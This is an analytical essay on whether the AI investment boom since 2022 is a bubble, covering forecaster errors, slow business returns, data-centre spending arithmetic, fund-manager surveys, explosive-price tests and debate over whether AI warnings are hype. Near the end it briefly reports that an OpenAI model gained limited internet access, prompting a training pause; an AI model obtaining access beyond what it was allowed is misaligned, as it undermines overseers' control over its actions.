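People who argue that bubbles are useful nearly always begin with railways or the internet, which changed the world and left famous companies behind. Other booms left much less. In 2017 and 2018 investors put billions of dollars into *initial coin offerings*, in which a company sells newly created digital tokens to pay for a project. Odlyzko (2020), in *An undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is*, cites a study that classed more than 80% of these offerings as outright scams. He also describes the nearly 200 projects that promoters launched in London around the South Sea Bubble of 1720, very few of which collected substantial sums from subscribers. Odlyzko still thinks that bubbles have helped to develop new technologies and kinds of business.

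Histories of manias are biased towards booms that ended badly. Kindleberger, for example, considered only booms that ended in a financial crisis, and most such histories leave out the successful railway boom of the 1830s.

People remember sceptics selectively too. Stoll's article is famous because he was wrong. Hardly anyone quotes the people who doubted the Segway, an electric scooter whose inventor said in 2001 that it would be to the car what the car had been to the horse and buggy. Its maker sold about 140,000 before it stopped production in 2020.

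To avoid these biases, researchers would have to choose booms before looking at their effects. Greenwood, Shleifer and You chose their 40 run-ups this way, but they measured only investors' returns. Measuring what customers gained from the same industries, and what they would have gained without the booms, would be much harder.

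## Does the AI boom since 2022 fit the pattern?

The AI boom began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is too early to judge it with hindsight, but by December 2026 there was evidence on all three kinds of doubt. People who doubted the technology had mostly been wrong. Those who doubted how soon companies would profit from it had been right more often, and investors were still arguing about the price.

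### The technology beat the forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the progress of several technologies. Some were experts in the subject, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with events for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI achieved on four of those questions.

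| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

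The four questions are not independent tests, since a single unexpected burst of progress in the field could explain all four results. The Olympiad result also slightly exaggerates the error, because forecasts of when AI would win gold could be checked this early only if AI won early. But other forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%.

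Some well-known doubts about AI have also held up poorly. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. ChatGPT could explain this by the end of the year. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus, appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 passed a series of professional exams. Marcus also complained that these systems state falsehoods with confidence, and they still do.

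In mathematics, scepticism about AI looked right for a shorter time. When the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, which contained a sign error.

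AI researchers' forecasts have also changed a lot. In a 2022 survey, the median estimate was that machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. When Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers a year later, the median date was 2047. A 13-year change in one year is a reason not to put much confidence in either date.

### Companies have been slower

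About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. These companies assessed themselves, and few can work out what their profit would have been without AI.

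*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) also found small effects, without relying on managers' opinions. It linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but any effect on their earnings or hours was smaller than 1%. The study covers early chatbots, not the *agents* of 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

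Stringham (2026), who helps medium-sized businesses adopt AI, writes in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* that he sees many managers build budgets around press releases and the fear of falling behind. He says executives hand out chatbot licences and expect the business to change. As an example of what works, he describes professional firms where junior staff once spent up to a week sorting a new client's documents, a job that can take less than a day with AI. Stringham sells this kind of help, so he has a financial interest in the view that companies need better plans rather than better models.

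Electricity is a well-known precedent for such a delay. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American factories took about four decades to get its full benefit. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. Output per worker rose quickly only in the 1920s, once they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. If AI requires similar changes, weak profits in 2026 are a poor guide to its eventual value. But the comparison cannot show how long the delay will last, and promoters of a useless technology could make the same comparison.

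In the 1980s, Roger Schank feared that AI would disappoint its corporate customers. Some are disappointed today, but they now question whether they use the models well enough to justify the bill.

### What the spending has to earn

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model in which companies spend about $765 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, and about $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Dionysius Lardner's question about the railways, how much customers would have to pay to make the spending worthwhile, applies here too.

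Railway lines lasted for decades, but AI chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, so their owners need the money back sooner. The table shows the yearly revenue that would justify the spending of 2026 alone if investors want a return of 10% a year and half of all revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs.

| If the equipment lasts | Owners must recover each year | Customers must pay each year |
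|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $308 billion | $615 billion |
| 5 years | $202 billion | $404 billion |
| 10 years | $125 billion | $249 billion |

If companies kept spending $765 billion a year on equipment that lasted five years, they would have five years' worth in use and would need it to bring in about $2 trillion a year. Gartner expected worldwide spending on all information technology to be about $6 trillion in 2026.

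That target is demanding but not absurd, because buildings and power lines outlast chips, and some of the return will come from better advertising or lower costs instead of sales of AI. But the return depends heavily on how soon customers arrive. By the same calculation, if they arrive two years late, equipment with a five-year life loses about 46% of its value, whereas an asset whose income grows for ever loses 16%. Surplus optical fibre could lie in the ground for seven years until people needed it, but chips left idle that long would be past their useful life.

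Wang and Chen count the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, as evidence that some AI shares have solid support. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter was $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centres. This supports Nvidia's own share price, but the money is other companies' spending on the boom, so it does not show that anybody will pay enough to use what those companies are building. Companies that sold equipment to the fibre networks of the late 1990s also had excellent revenue until the network builders stopped buying.

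The share offering of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may be the clearest test of what investors will pay. 赵's *对冲基金界乔丹”：AI“几乎肯定”目前处于泡沫之中*, an article on the Chinese finance site Wallstreetcn, reports that the company could spend as much as $750 billion on computing over the next few years and that the offering might be among the largest ever. Fortune reports that Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026, under rules that leave outside shareholders almost no control. On 19 November, *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo, said that the offering would be priced that week.

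Until then, most Americans who wanted to bet on AI had to buy shares in companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, which also earn money in many other ways. Anthropic does little besides AI, so it comes close to what Goldfarb and Kirsch call a pure play, one of the four things they think make a bubble more likely.

### What fund managers said in November

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month. In November 2026 it questioned 169 of them, who managed $461 billion between them. John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, a Reuters report, and the Russian daily Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) give these results:

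| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Managers overweight in technology shares (net) | 37% | 12% |
| Managers overweight in shares of all kinds (net) | 44% | 41% |
| Expect a big data-centre owner to announce a spending cut within six months | 30% | 52% |
| Name an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk" | 23% | 34% |
| Average cash holding | 3.9% | 3.6% |

A manager is *overweight* in technology if it makes up more of her portfolio than of the index she measures herself against. The net figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight, so 50% over and 13% under would give 37%. The fall to 12% was the largest in any month since June 2006, but managers did not necessarily sell two thirds of their technology shares. Many may have moved only from slightly above the index to level with it.

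A record 38% also said companies were investing too much. Stringham describes that as a net figure too, in which case the actual share was higher. Only 16% wanted companies to raise their capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to HedgeCo's article.

The managers were worried about AI spending but not about shares in general. They cut their cash, only 3% expected a recession, and they were still slightly overweight in technology. A manager who named an AI bubble as a "tail risk" may also have thought a crash improbable, because a tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage.

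Bank of America's strategists concluded that the euphoria about AI had ended, but that investors were not yet frightened enough for technology shares to be a good buy. In the past, the best time to buy had been when fund managers were underweight in the sector. On this reasoning, widespread scepticism is a reason to buy, so sceptics may lose money once most investors agree with them.

### Griffin and Marks

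Ken Griffin runs Citadel, a hedge fund firm that manages $77 billion. On 20 October 2026 he said that AI was "almost certainly" in a bubble and that American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from it, according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). But he argued that bubbles usually accompany great changes in the economy and that the companies that survive this one will lead their markets for decades, adding that he wished he had not sold his Amazon shares.

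At Davos in January, Griffin had called AI garbage. In less than a year he had dropped most of his doubts about the technology but still had, or had developed, doubts about the price. He gave no date or figure, so almost anything short of a smooth rise could count as proof that he was right.

Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, sets a stricter test. In *On Bubble Watch* (2025), a memo to clients, he argued that a bubble is more a state of mind than a calculation. Prices must have risen fast, but investors must also adore the companies, fear being left out, and believe that "there's no price too high", so that they no longer see risk. By this standard, the managers in Bank of America's survey do not seem to be in a bubble, since an AI bubble is the danger they mention most.

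In *Is It a Bubble?* (2025), Marks worried about companies that borrow to build data centres, and advised investors neither to stake everything on AI nor to stay out completely.

Griffin and Marks disagree partly about what "bubble" means. Griffin could be right that prices are too high and Marks right that investors are not euphoric. If a bubble is a gap between price and fundamental value, anxious investors can create one as easily as cheerful ones, for example by buying overpriced assets in the hope of selling before prices fall. Investors' mood may still affect what happens later, because people who expect trouble tend to borrow less and are less likely to sell in a panic. But the fund managers' low cash holdings suggest that they had prepared less thoroughly than their answers implied.

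### A test for explosive prices

Some economists try to detect bubbles from prices alone, starting from a theory of bubbles among rational investors. Suppose a share is worth 100 and investors require a return of 9% a year, which they receive as 5% in dividends and 4% in growth of the share's value. If the share trades at 110, the extra 10 pays no dividends, so it has to grow by the full 9% a year to be worth holding. After 40 years, the share's true value is 480 and the bubble has grown from 10 to 314. The growth rate of the price therefore rises from about 4.5% a year at the start to about 6% after 40 years.

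The test looks for this acceleration with an equation such as

price today = constant + multiplier × price yesterday + random shock

If the multiplier is 1, today's price doesn't help predict whether the price will rise tomorrow. If it is above 1, the next expected rise grows with the price, and the series is called *explosive*.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, estimated the multiplier for twelve large technology companies, adding one day of prices at a time. They signalled the start of an explosive period when the number of days times (multiplier − 1) stayed above a threshold for two months. An older version of the test assumes that daily shocks are always about the same size, so it tends to wrongly classify turbulent periods as explosive. For 2022 to 2026, the older test picked out eleven of the twelve companies. Sarkar and Wells's version, which allows the size of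 the shocks to vary, picked out six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Palantir, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Meta, Tesla and the chip-equipment maker ASML did not qualify, and neither did the Nasdaq index.

Even the six results are uncertain. In their simulations, ordinary wandering prices crossed the threshold about one time in ten, so twelve ordinary shares would produce about one false alarm. Only Micron's 95% range of plausible multipliers lay entirely above 1.

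The larger problem is that the test uses only prices. Over 1,000 trading days, the threshold corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.0007 a day, or growth of roughly 19% a year. A company whose profits and share price both grew steadily at 25% a year could cross it without any bubble. Wang and Chen object more generally that such tests can find explosive prices but cannot prove that investors are irrational.

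Investors also can't tell from a signal when to sell. Sarkar and Wells's test dates the start of the dot-com boom's explosive period to April 1995. Even at its lowest point in October 2002, the Nasdaq was above its April 1995 level. They date the end of Nvidia's explosive period to September 2024, but its shares reached $147 that November, up from about $18 at the start of 2023.

Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, looked for warning signs of a bubble in how scientists cite one another. They compared 1994 to 2001 with 2017 to 2024 and found that the citation patterns of the dot-com years did not carry over to AI. They concluded that AI was either a new kind of bubble or no bubble at all. With only one earlier boom to learn from, they could hardly have reached a more definite conclusion.

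Wang and Chen argue that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. They are most suspicious of highly valued private developers of AI models, software firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and least suspicious of the large chip companies. Judging these parts separately is more useful than giving one verdict on AI as a whole. But the parts depend on one another, because the chip companies' profits come from customers whose profits are in doubt.

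### Why loud doubts have not stopped the spending

Even the people building AI have publicly voiced doubts about the boom. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. That November, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the BBC that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including his own, would be immune if it collapsed.

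An information cascade is therefore an unlikely explanation for the boom in AI shares. A little public news can break a cascade, and investors in AI shares get some every day. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model, and American and European technology shares lost about $1 trillion, according to Chelikavada and Bennett. The building continued, and by March 2026 Nvidia was worth $4.49 trillion, more than before the fall. Copying is more plausible among the companies that buy AI, since they can see that a rival has signed a contract but not whether the rival gained anything from it.

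The race between builders fits the evidence better. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that an AI bubble was quite possible and that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of being too slow was higher. His reasoning is close to that of the two companies that each build a network although both expect to lose money. However, executives have an interest in describing it this way, because a rival's spending is a more respectable reason for spending than their own ambition.

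The race would also explain why fund managers and executives want different things. In November, 42% of fund managers wanted companies to strengthen their finances and 33% wanted them to pay more to shareholders, Kommersant reports. The race is mostly waste for a manager who owns shares in several of the competing companies, because she gains nothing when one takes business from another. But an executive who drops out of the race first may lose his market.

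The theory that traders knowingly ride a bubble fits less well. Professionals who doubt a boom while holding its shares are behaving as the theory predicts. Many of them also cut back at once after a public event, since worry about data-centre spending sent technology shares down after the American elections in November. But the theory relies on traders not knowing how many others share their doubts, and in this boom a bank publishes how many do every month. Many managers may simply think the shares are expensive but still likely to rise, which is an ordinary opinion about risk.

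The promise-requirement cycle is easier to recognise. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, began as a loose idea and has become a term in contracts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI's arrival as the point at which OpenAI's systems could earn at least $100 billion in profits. Governments have also turned the promise into a contest between countries. Supporters of Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for data centres, defend it partly by citing competition from China, much as European officials once cited competition from Japan to defend their own television standard.

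### Are warnings about AI a form of advertising?

Some critics argue that predictions of disaster feed the boom. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, quotes Vinsel's complaint about critics who "invert boosters' messages". These critics accept the promoters' claim that a technology is immensely powerful, but call it bad instead of good. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast with Vinsel, applies this idea to warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and suggests that people give such warnings when they are selling something.

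Frightening stories do spread. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, follows the reception of a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Headlines turned this into a prediction that 47% of all jobs would be automated by 2034. An OECD study that put the American figure at 9% got far less attention, as did a survey in which experts expected new jobs to balance the lost ones. Audétat thinks the alarm helped to attract investment and pushed governments to draw up AI strategies. This pessimistic story became less accurate as it spread, as did the optimistic claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

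Belsunces Gonçalves calls talk of AGI *deep hype*. Ordinary hype makes short-term promises, but deep hype predicts a transformation of civilisation at an undefined future date, so nobody can check it now. In his view, predicted dangers feed the hype just as predicted benefits do. He calls these dangers "wishful worries" and argues that they draw attention from present harms and let technology leaders pose as guardians of humanity. One of his examples is Altman, who warned American senators about AI in 2023 while another of his companies was selling a way to tell people from machines.

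Belsunces Gonçalves's argument has weak points. He examined public statements by prominent people. These can show that warnings benefit a company, but not that the company issued them for that reason. A warning can also be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. He also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which was already disputed in 2025 and is harder to maintain now that AI produces original mathematics.

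Many of the warnings about AI came from people with no AI company to promote. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that machines might pursue goals their makers had specified badly. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to today's systems, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at a non-profit institute, has called for everyone to stop building advanced AI. His warnings may bring the institute donations, but they are unlikely to raise the share price of companies that build AI.

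Investors disagree about whether fear helps business. If warnings about AI were good advertising, the people with the most money in AI should like them, but Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known technology investors, dislikes them. He has written that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and he compared such preventable deaths to murder.

The companies' behaviour is better evidence than their statements, because delay costs money and a company that wanted only publicity could have published a warning and kept to its timetable. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October,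 after one of them gained limited access to the internet. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a six-week delay would cost about $1.4 billion.

A sceptic can answer that a company loses little from such a delay compared with what it gains. Anthropic announced its delay a few weeks after filing to sell shares, when a reputation for caution was valuable, and it continued smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delays are therefore fairly good evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but they do little to show that the companies will give up much to avoid it.

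People without a stake also disagree about how great the danger is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' predictions of AI's progress have since turned out to be further off than the experts'. This is little reason to prefer the experts' estimate of the risk, because the institute found almost no connection between people's accuracy so far and their views of the long-term risks.
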